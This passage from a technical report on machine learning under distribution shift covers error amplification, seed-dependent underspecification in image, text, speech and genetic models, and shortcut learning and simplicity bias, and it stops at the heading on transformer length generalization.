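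In general, the squared error of disagreement-based regression on Q is at most 17e² plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. Inputs on which the returned hypothesis is off by less than 4e contribute up to (4e)² = 16e², and the rest contribute up to another e². For e = 0.05, 17e² is 0.0425, compared with a worst case of 0.0625 for least squares at C = 25. At C = 100, the worst case for least squares rises to 0.25, while the bound for disagreement-based regression does not change.

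The guarantee needs no information about Q, and a variant of the method works without knowing e. But the method has no known efficient implementation, because dropping examples makes the objective discontinuous and hard to minimize. The analysis also assumes a finite class, a bounded density ratio and a hypothesis that is close to the truth at every input. The last assumption cannot be weakened to closeness on average over P. A class containing only the bad predictor would meet that weaker condition, but any method that returns a member of the class would have the large error on Q. In some reinforcement learning problems, no data-efficient method can avoid the amplification.

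A simpler idea is to minimize the largest error on any training example instead of the average error. Amortila and colleagues show that this can fail when labels are noisy. Suppose there is only one possible input, and its label is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The correct prediction is 0.25, but this method would choose 0.5, because 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, while 0.25 is off by 0.75 whenever the label is 1.

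### Amplification in sequence models

A similar effect occurs in models that generate sequences one symbol at a time, as language models do, even when P and Q are the same. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with sequences of H zeros and ones. Each symbol is a fair coin flip after a common prompt, but always a one after a rare prompt, which has probability 1/H. The model has a single parameter, between 0 and 1, for both prompts. Raising it makes ones much more likely after the rare prompt and slightly more likely after the common one. At zero, the model is exactly right after the common prompt but badly wrong after the rare one.

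For H = 100, maximum likelihood raises the parameter to 1. This lowers the rare prompt's contribution to the average log loss by 0.38 and raises the common prompt's by only 0.12. The rare prompt has so much influence because a model of fair coin flips gives a run of 100 ones a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the log loss penalizes such small probabilities heavily. After the common prompt, the fitted model produces 52.5 ones on average instead of 50, a shift of half a standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues measure error by squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. By this measure, the fitted model is about four times as far from the truth as the model with the parameter at zero, and about 300 times as far for sequences of 10,000 symbols.

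Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, had shown that this growth with length comes from misspecification. The guarantee for maximum likelihood doesn't worsen with sequence length if the class is correct, but if the class is misspecified, any training objective that adds up a loss for each symbol can multiply the best achievable error by a factor proportional to H. Another method keeps the factor constant but is computationally impractical. For a simple family of linear models, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm whose factor grows at most with the square root of H. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm that returns a member of the class can do substantially better across problems of every dimension.

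### Inputs that P never produces

Bounds that depend on C are useless when Q includes inputs that P never produces, because the density ratio is infinite on those inputs. In the coloured-shapes example, half of the objects under Q are red squares or round blue shapes, which never occur under P.

Two worlds can have the same training data even though shape determines the kind of object in one and colour does in the other. The hypothesis class contains the true rule in both. A learner can't tell which world it is in, so it gives each red square or round blue shape the same label in both. The correct labels for these objects are opposite in the two worlds, so each answer is wrong in one of them. The learner's error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 50%, so its error is at least 25% in one of them, however many training examples it sees.

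*Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a result by Ben-David and Urner (2012) that successful adaptation is impossible in general without some assumption linking the training and test distributions, such as a bounded density ratio. One way around this is to let the learner abstain. In one version, described in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), the learner either returns a classifier with low error on the test set or rejects the whole set.

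Abstention helps only if the learner may abstain often enough. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) derives an exact limit for a learner that must answer at least a share β of inputs from Q and be wrong on at most a share α of its answers. Even if the learner makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, it can meet both requirements only if at most a share 1 − (1 − α)β of inputs from Q are ones that P never produces. For example, a learner that must answer 90% of the time with at most 5% errors can tolerate at most 14.5% unfamiliar inputs, however much training data it has.

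A correct class protects against unfamiliar inputs if it is small enough for data from P to identify the true hypothesis. This is why three points were enough to recover the parabola, and why the linear regressions of Ge and colleagues work far from the training inputs. But shrinking the class makes underspecification less likely and misspecification on Q more likely.

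## Do identically trained networks fail in different ways?

Identically trained networks often fail in different ways. Networks that score the same on held-out data from P can differ by tens of percentage points on Q, even when only the random seed differed in training. In other cases, they all fail badly and by similar amounts, so the differences between them explain little of the drop in accuracy.

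### Retraining with a new random seed

A random-number generator sets a neural network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, and a number called the seed determines the generator's output. In the founding experiments, reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues train one network on one dataset many times, changing only the seed. They confirm that the copies do about equally well on held-out data from P, then compare them on stress tests.

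If two copies reach the near-optimal set and tie on P but behave differently on Q, the set must contain hypotheses that differ on Q, and the seed decided between them. A structural conflict alone would give both copies the same faults. The difference in their performance on Q is also a lower bound on the worse copy's selection gap, because the best hypothesis in the set performs at least as well on Q as the better copy.

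The main image experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by the object they show. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and thirty copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection. They then tested all the copies on corrupted versions of ImageNet's held-out photographs. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, and the drop in accuracy from the uncorrupted photographs in percentage points.

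| Photographs | ResNet-50 | Fall | BiT | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 75.9 (0.1) | – | 86.2 (0.1) | – |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 56.2 | 55.5 (0.8) | 30.7 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 66.8 | 46.2 (1.9) | 40.0 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 65.9 | 51.5 (0.8) | 34.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 15.2 | 72.3 (0.2) | 13.9 |

Copies can also differ in which pictures they get wrong. Two copies of ResNet-50 give different answers on 16% of ImageNet photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the shift. Pairs disagree on 25% of ImageNet photographs from the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares. The networks are also right on only 26% of ObjectNet, so there are many more errors on which they can differ. Still, the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet have a standard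 deviation of only 0.2 points, so average accuracy doesn't show that they make different mistakes.

### Eyes, pronouns and genes

The same team trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera type supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a significance test indicated that sample size was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had similar calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

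A parallel test on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The identically trained networks differed more than expected by chance on only one of four skin types (p = 0.03). With four tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time.

For text, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a language model trained first on large amounts of unlabelled text (pretraining) and then on a particular task (fine-tuning). They pretrained BERT with five random seeds and fine-tuned each version with twenty, which gave 100 models. All 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on working out whom a pronoun refers to. The stress test used sentences in which grammar and meaning settle the answer, and measured how strongly each model's answers correlated with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, judging how similar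 two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Held-out accuracy barely predicted either correlation, so a model can do well on these tasks without strong gender stereotypes.

In their genetic example, D'Amour and colleagues varied the choice of genetic variants rather than the random seed. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that researchers group them into clusters and use one variant from each, and the choice hardly affects accuracy on P. D'Amour and colleagues used data from a mostly British population to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores did about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135,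 so a score's rank in one population was a poor guide to its rank in the other.

### Noise and real differences

Some variation between seeds is an artefact of finite test sets. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of a small image classifier and split the test set in half. The copies that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average copy by only 0.02 points on the other. They had happened to get a few more images right in the first half, and were no better as classifiers.

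Jordan derives the size of this noise for problems with two classes, assuming calibration across seeds, which means that among the images that 30% of the copies call a cat, for example, 30% are cats. If all copies also have the same true error rate, the variance of their measured error is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation between equally good networks is 0.16 percentage points.

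Jordan then removed the noise from the results of 1,000 ImageNet classifiers. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same kinds of objects. On each of the study's three shifted test sets, the variance was at least six times that on a test set that closely imitated ImageNet. Real differences between seeds therefore appeared mainly under shift, as one would expect from underspecification, though 0.257 points is still small.

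D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points under pixelation, which is far too large to be noise. ImageNet has 50,000 held-out photographs, so if mistakes were independent from one photograph to the next, noise would contribute a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points.

### The loss that all seeds share

The average ResNet-50 loses 56 points of accuracy on pixelated photographs. If the fifty scores follow a normal distribution, the best copy should score about 25%, so choosing it would recover about 5 of those points. For low contrast and motion blur, the best copy would recover less than 2 of about 66 points. The seed experiments show that ResNet-50 is underspecified, but the differences between seeds don't explain most of its loss in accuracy.

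The same paper gives a theoretical example of a failure that depends entirely on the seed. It uses very large two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Any two seeds give practically the same risk on P, but there is a small shift of the inputs that triples one network's risk and leaves the other's almost unchanged. Unlike pixelation, which damages every copy, this shift does little harm to most of them.

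Part of the shared loss may be unavoidable, since pixelation destroys detail. But BiT classifies 55.5% of the same photographs correctly, so at least 36 percentage points of the average ResNet-50's error on them are avoidable in principle. BiT is a larger network trained on different data, so its success doesn't show that ResNet-50 could do as well.

The avoidable part could be misspecification, structural conflict, or a selection failure caused by an inductive bias that all seeds share. If this bias steers every copy away from good parameters, the seed experiment will not detect the selection failure. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator that does not explore the whole near-optimal set.

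They also suggest that underspecification may account for a larger part of the remaining loss as models grow. The table gives mixed support for this. The standard deviation between copies, as a share of the average fall, is larger for BiT than for ResNet-50 on low-contrast photographs (4.8% against 1.2%) but smaller on pixelated ones (2.6% against 4.3%).

### BERT and word order

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting parameters of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out data.

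The stress test contained sentence pairs for which simple word matching gives the wrong answer. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both sentences use the same words. On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. The average model was wrong 81% of the time. At least 47 of those 81 points were a selection gap, at a tolerance of just over one point on P.

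Every model did worse than chance on other pairs. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced", although the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. Average accuracy on pairs like this was 5%, and no model scored above 14%, while random guessing would score 50%. The best model was only 9 points above the average, so the comparison between seeds can attribute only 9 of the 95 lost points to selection.

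The differences between seeds seem to reflect distinct strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites Juneja and colleagues' finding that, among the same 100 models, those that used word order and those that only matched words lie in separate basins (regions of parameter values with low training loss).

### When accuracy on P predicts accuracy on Q

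On many image datasets, accuracy on P is an excellent guide to accuracy on Q, which it would not be if the seed mattered this much there. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each model's accuracy on P against its accuracy on Q, after rescaling both axes to stretch out values near 0% and 100%. The points often fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variance for 219 ImageNet models tested on newly collected photographs, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite images from later years.

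These lines usually lie below the line of equal accuracy on P and Q. For models on such a line, accuracy on P predicts how much accuracy they lose on Q. Two models with equal accuracy on P will therefore have nearly equal accuracy on Q, and most of the loss is common to all the models.

The lines are compatible with the weak correlations between seeds, partly because the models of Miller and colleagues range from very poor to very good, whereas copies of ResNet-50 differ by a fraction of a point on P. Even a perfect line would therefore predict only small differences between the copies on Q. How well the line fits also depends on the kind of shift. It accounted for 99% of the variance with simulated fog, but only 44% with one kind of random pixel noise. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do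 in real pictures, the figure rose to 93%.

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test breast cancer detection. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. If all the network designs in the study are treated as a single hypothesis class, misspecification and conflict can explain little of the error, because the best model reached 95% in both settings. A model at 50% therefore has a selection gap of about 45 points. Design contributed as well as luck, since large differences between designs remained after the researchers averaged each one over ten runs.

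Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a conflict between accuracy on P and accuracy on Q in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that others had trained on the dataset with different seeds, and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better on P did worse on Q. This trade-off was not visible when they plotted all ten networks together using only the versions with ten passes. Those versions had similar accuracy on P and widely varying accuracy on Q, the usual sign of underspecification. Teney and colleagues call the trade-off "misspecification", but in this report's terms it is structural conflict. The differences on P were small, so allowing a modest tolerance in accuracy on P would reclassify much of it as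 a selection failure.

They found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to produce an inverse correlation.

A model that does well on one shifted test set may not do well on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence implies another, and tested them on seven other datasets during training. After they controlled for accuracy on P, results on two shifted datasets could rise together for one model and move in opposite directions for another. A team that uses one stress test to pick the best of many seeds can't assume that the same seed will be best under other shifts.

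### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A close replication comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model built on a two-billion-parameter language model, training it on 460 hours of audiobooks with six different random seeds. Word error rates on held-out audiobooks differed by at most 0.04 points between seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on audiobooks did worst. With a model four times as large and three seeds, the largest difference was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

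Every run started from the same parameters, so the starting point could not explain the spread. Switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, left 78% of the variation in the study's main measure of unequal performance between ethnic groups. The order of the training examples is the most likely remaining cause, though Ginjala and colleagues did not control every source of randomness in the hardware. Training for three passes instead of one increased the variation. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's influence on most measures, which fits the idea that data can determine what P left open.

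Fine-tuned language models also vary, but some of that variation is already present on P. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances in accuracy across five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of 4.3 points on one standard language task and under 0.3 on another. When seeds differ by several points on P, the first condition of the experiment fails, possibly because training was unstable or the test set was small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that retraining moved scores on a 1,000-question benchmark about twice as much as the usual sampling error, so a difference between two training methods with one run each may be largely due to the seeds.

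Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, studied ten-year survival in 85,432 prostate cancer patients. A neural network and a model built from decision trees learned different relations between cancer stage and survival from the same data. Both implied that, with everything else equal, a later stage sometimes improves a patient's chances. The study compares types of model, not seeds. When the team constrained the tree model to respect the relations that clinicians expect, it performed as well on P as before, so the original fault looks like a selection failure and not a structural conflict.

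Results for pretraining are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new pretraining runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, nine seeds at each of five sizes. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next word. The models' predictions first converged, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. This second convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest. Models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so even models that agree on most text may differ on inputs that were scarce in training.

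## Why do networks rely on shortcut features when better features fit the data equally well?

Neural networks learn some features much sooner than others. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. Once the features learned early classify the training examples correctly, little loss remains to drive the learning of other features. If the network learns the same features first with every random seed, retraining gives the same faulty solution.

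### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on held-out data from P but fails in more demanding tests. In the paper's example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A standard network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

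That network was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which would have kept it from using location. This part of the inductive bias comes from the architecture, so it is the same for every seed.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to return simple functions. Researchers have used it to explain why large networks generalize well on P despite having enough parameters to memorize their training examples. But if the simplest rule that fits P is a shortcut, the same tendency causes a selection failure in every copy, so comparing seeds cannot detect it. To show that training could have returned a better rule, researchers have to change something other than the seed, for instance by removing the shortcut from the training data.

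### One simple feature among 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran experiments on synthetic datasets in which each input is a list of numbers, any one of which is enough to determine the label. One number is a simple feature. It lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. The others are "slab" features, whose values fall into separate bands that alternate between the classes. A five-slab feature has five bands, so separating the classes with it takes four thresholds.

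Shah and colleagues test which features a trained network uses by replacing a feature's value in each test example with its value in another example picked at random. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. If the network's performance falls to chance, the network depends on that feature. If randomizing all the other features at once doesn't change performance, the network uses none of them.

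Randomizing the simple feature reduced performance to chance. Randomizing all the complex slab features changed neither performance nor the scores the network uses to choose its answers. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. A network with 2,000 hidden units still relied entirely on the simple feature when the data also contained 249 complex ones.

The networks could learn the slab features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. The hypothesis class therefore contains a rule that is perfect both on P and on a Q where the simple feature is random. A network trained with the simple feature present is right only half the time on that Q, so the selection gap is 50 percentage points and the other two gaps are zero. Averaging the predictions of independently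 trained networks did not help, because the combined model still ignored every complex feature.

In a version with images, each picture shows a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit. This case is less clear-cut because one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so a rule based on vehicles would lower its accuracy on P by about 4.6 points. If the tolerance is smaller than that, the failure counts as structural conflict. However, a different training method can change what networks learn from such pictures. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds with a constrained form of gradient descent, and the middle layers of networks from later rounds held substantially more information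 about the vehicles.

Simplicity bias can make networks rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the label better. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it gave the right label only 95% of the time, while each slab feature still predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out data, even after an extensive search over training settings. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%. The bias therefore lowers accuracy by about 5 points on P itself, so anyone who also trained a network without the simple feature could detect the problem using ordinary held-out data. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in images that differ mainly in texture. Networks learned from a few low-frequency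 components, which capture coarse patterns, although the many high-frequency components predicted the label better.

### A stable order of preference

The slab features are artificial, but networks also have consistent preferences among ordinary visual features. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each indicated the class perfectly, then tested the networks on pictures in which these features indicated different classes. For example, if class 1 had consisted of small red squares and class 2 of large blue ellipses, a network that assigned a small blue square to class 2 would be relying on colour.

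Scimeca and colleagues found that networks of three quite different designs all relied on colour. When the correct label was defined by any other feature, two of the designs had 33% accuracy, which is chance with three classes. The third, a convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten random initializations gave much the same ranking. When the researchers left colour out, size became the dominant feature. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to rely most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, which could make a classifier unfair even if all three predicted the label equally well in training.

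To explain this order, Scimeca and colleagues looked at how much of the parameter space leads to each solution. They trained networks to use a particular feature, moved their parameters a random distance away, and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had used colour returned to it even from far away, while those that had used another feature drifted towards colour as the distance grew. If colour rules take up most of the volume of the near-optimal set, training from a random starting point will probably end at one.

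Simple functions may occupy more volume in parameter space because fewer parameters have to take particular values. A convolutional network needed about 1,200 parameters to memorize the training labels by colour, 4,600 by size, 17,600 by shape and more than 273,000 by orientation. This matches the order in which the networks used the features. The volume measurements match that order less exactly because they rank shape above size. They also cover only the regions around particular solutions, and gradient descent does not pick a solution at random from the whole near-optimal set.

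### Simplicity depends on the network

A feature that looks simple to a person may be hard for a particular network to learn. In *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) added an extra channel to small colour photographs, containing a noisy pattern from which a linear rule could predict the label. A fully connected network always used the pattern. Two convolutional networks used it only when it lay in a direction to which their architecture was sensitive before training. Otherwise they classified the photographs by their content, which required a far more complex rule and gave lower accuracy on held-out data. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose the noise level to make the switch between pattern and content easy to see, so the experiment shows that networks can learn a complex rule when a simpler one is available, but not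 how often they do.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times larger. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this excess grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of it. A standard image classifier showed a similar bias on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the class. When the circle was larger, the classifier relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour was more predictive.

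### Learning as compression

How much evidence does it take to move a network from an easy feature to a harder one? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this by treating learning as data compression. Imagine sending the labels of N photographs to someone who already has the photographs. One way is a two-part code, which first describes a rule for predicting the labels and then supplies whatever information the rule leaves out. If the rule p takes L(p) bits to describe, the expected total is

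L(p) + N × (average of −log₂ p(y|x)),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label y of photograph x. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose there are three candidate rules for deciding whether a photograph shows a cow. The first detects grass, takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time on P. The second detects the animal's shape, takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. The third combines shape with a memorized list of photographers' watermarks that tend to appear on pictures of cows. It takes 5,000 bits and is right 99.9% of the time. If each rule's confidence matches its accuracy, encoding a label takes an average of 0.469 bits under the first rule, 0.081 under the second and 0.011 under the third.

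| Rule | Total for 1,000 photographs | Total for 5,000 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 569 bits | 2,445 bits | 47,000 bits |
| Shape | 1,081 bits | 1,404 bits | 9,079 bits |
| Shape and watermarks | 5,011 bits | 5,057 bits | 6,141 bits |

The grass rule gives the shortest code for small datasets. The shape rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.388 bits per photograph, so it gives the shortest code once there are about 2,300 photographs. By the same calculation, the watermark rule gives the shortest code once there are about 58,000. If Q contains cows on beaches and pictures by new photographers, only the shape rule keeps its accuracy, so more data first improves accuracy on Q and then reduces it.

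The harmful switch is a structural conflict because the watermark rule is better on P, though only by 0.9 points. In contrast, the learner relies on grass early on only because it has too few examples to justify the longer description of the shape rule, which is 9 points more accurate on P. More data from P can cure this failure. But if grass and shape both predicted the label perfectly, neither rule would need extra bits to specify the labels. The total description length would stay at 100 bits for grass and 1,000 bits for shape for any number of photographs, so the learner would never abandon the shortcut.

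Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a watermark. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and found the size at which the feature the networks mainly used changed. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across many noise settings and numbers of watermarks. However, the networks shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

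The theory explains less than this correlation may suggest. Nobody can compute the shortest description of a rule exactly, so Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by training networks on data in which only one feature carries information. The more slowly a network's predictions improve as examples are added, the longer the estimated description. The theory thus predicts which feature a network will use when several are present from how quickly it learns each one alone, but it does not explain why some features are quicker to learn.

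### How a shortcut suppresses the true feature

Proofs about shallow networks show more directly how gradient descent favours a simple feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) study data whose features are independent of each other within each class. A single threshold on one feature separates the classes perfectly, while the other features need more complicated rules. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a very wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending only on the simple feature if training converges. This holds however many complex features there are, even if those features would also classify the data perfectly.

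*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) tracks training step by step under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step. Every input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third value is a shortcut that equals the label except in a small share λ of cases. The remaining values are random.

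XOR is hard to learn because neither of the first two values predicts the label without the other, whereas the shortcut predicts it on its own. At the start of training, the weights for both features grow exponentially, but the initial growth of the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about √d. The shortcut therefore dominates early. The network soon classifies most examples confidently, and examples with a low loss contribute little to further changes in the parameters. This slows the growth of the shortcut weights and almost stops the growth of the XOR weights.

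LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. The same amount of training would have been enough for the network to learn XOR without the shortcut. Since XOR always gives the right label and the shortcut does not, this is a selection failure rather than a structural conflict.

The proof requires exceptions to be very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. But in simulations with 100 values per input, the shortcut still suppressed XOR when 10% of examples were exceptions. When exceptions were common enough, the network learned XOR and eventually classified both groups perfectly, though some of its hidden units still represented the shortcut while others represented XOR.

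In a simplified model of a single hidden unit, once the shortcut has stopped growing, the XOR weight grows at a rate proportional to 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This expression is about 0.40 when λ is 10% and 0.014 when it is 0.1%, so XOR grows nearly thirty times more slowly with the rarer exceptions. With no exceptions the rate is zero because, as in the two-part code, nothing favors replacing a shortcut that is always right on P.

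### Sorting the standard benchmarks

Reliance on a shortcut is a structural conflict if the shortcut predicts the label on P better than the true feature does, by more than the tolerance. If it doesn't, and the network can learn the true feature, the reliance is a selection failure.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the problem is which features the network selects. The dataset consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird's species determines the label, while the background matches the label in 95% of the training pictures. Morwani and colleagues found that networks trained on this dataset depend on only a few directions in the input, although other directions also carry useful information. Methods that retrain only a network's last layer assume that the network has already learned to recognise the bird but gives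 too much weight to the background.

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the original coloured-digits benchmark, introduced in 2019, to contain a structural conflict. The label indicates whether a digit is below five, but they flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. Colour predicts it correctly 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. A network that minimizes its average error on P should therefore use colour, and simplicity bias is not needed to explain why it does. The digits of Marty and colleagues may or may not contain this conflict, depending on how much noise is added to each feature.

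It is harder to tell whether shape predicts the label as well as texture does. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. They point out that texture is highly useful for recognising objects in standard datasets, and that models limited to small patches of an image do surprisingly well. But this doesn't show that texture is more predictive than shape. An earlier study led by Geirhos reported that increasing networks' reliance on shape improved both accuracy and robustness, which is evidence against a trade-off between the two. Settling the question would require comparing the best classifier that uses only shape with the best one that uses only texture.

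| Benchmark | True feature's accuracy on P | Shortcut's accuracy on P | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slab features | 100% | 100% | Selection |
| Slab features with a noisy simple feature | 100% | 95% | Selection, with a loss on P as well |
| Digits above vehicles | About 95% as learned | 100% | Selection if the tolerance is about 5 points or more |
| XOR | 100% | Just under 100% | Selection |
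| Waterbirds | 100% | 95% | Selection |
| Original coloured digits | 75% | 85% on average | Structural conflict if the tolerance is below 10 points |
| Texture against shape | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |

The percentages for Waterbirds and the coloured digits describe how the designers built the data. A network trained on few pictures may identify the bird correctly less than 95% of the time, in which case the background predicts the label better in practice.

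### When the simplest solution generalizes

Simplicity bias helps whenever the simplest good rule on P also works on Q. In Marty and colleagues' second scenario, the shape of the digit was easier to learn than the watermarks but less predictive. Networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermarks as the data grew. With a stronger simplicity bias, they would have kept using shape, the right feature, at larger dataset sizes. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' convolutional networks would also have done better on held-out data if they had used the linear pattern instead of the photographs.

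Simplicity also seems to play a part in grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on held-out data only much later. Yunis reproduced this with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned addition with wraparound, as on a clock, and with a twelve-layer network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. In both cases, performance on held-out data suddenly improved as the effective rank of the network's weights fell. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the weights use. One interpretation is that the network first memorizes its examples, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then pushes it towards a simpler solution that generalizes. Consistent with this, networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorize, ended up with higher-rank weights than networks trained on true labels.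 However, the held-out data in these experiments came from P, and a low-rank solution can also be a shortcut. The networks that Morwani and colleagues analysed depend on a single direction in the input, and they fail when that feature stops predicting the label.

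## Why do transformers fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on?

Transformers fail on long inputs for two reasons. On some tasks, no setting of a given transformer's parameters gives the right answer at every length. On others, such a setting exists, but training on short inputs finds a different one that works only on short inputs. Length generalization means success on inputs longer than any in the training data. Here P consists of short inputs and Q of longer ones. Most experiments use small, exactly defined tasks, such as sorting or counting, so researchers can sometimes prove whether the hypothesis class contains a solution, then train many copies of the transformer to see how often training finds it.

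### Attention, depth and position

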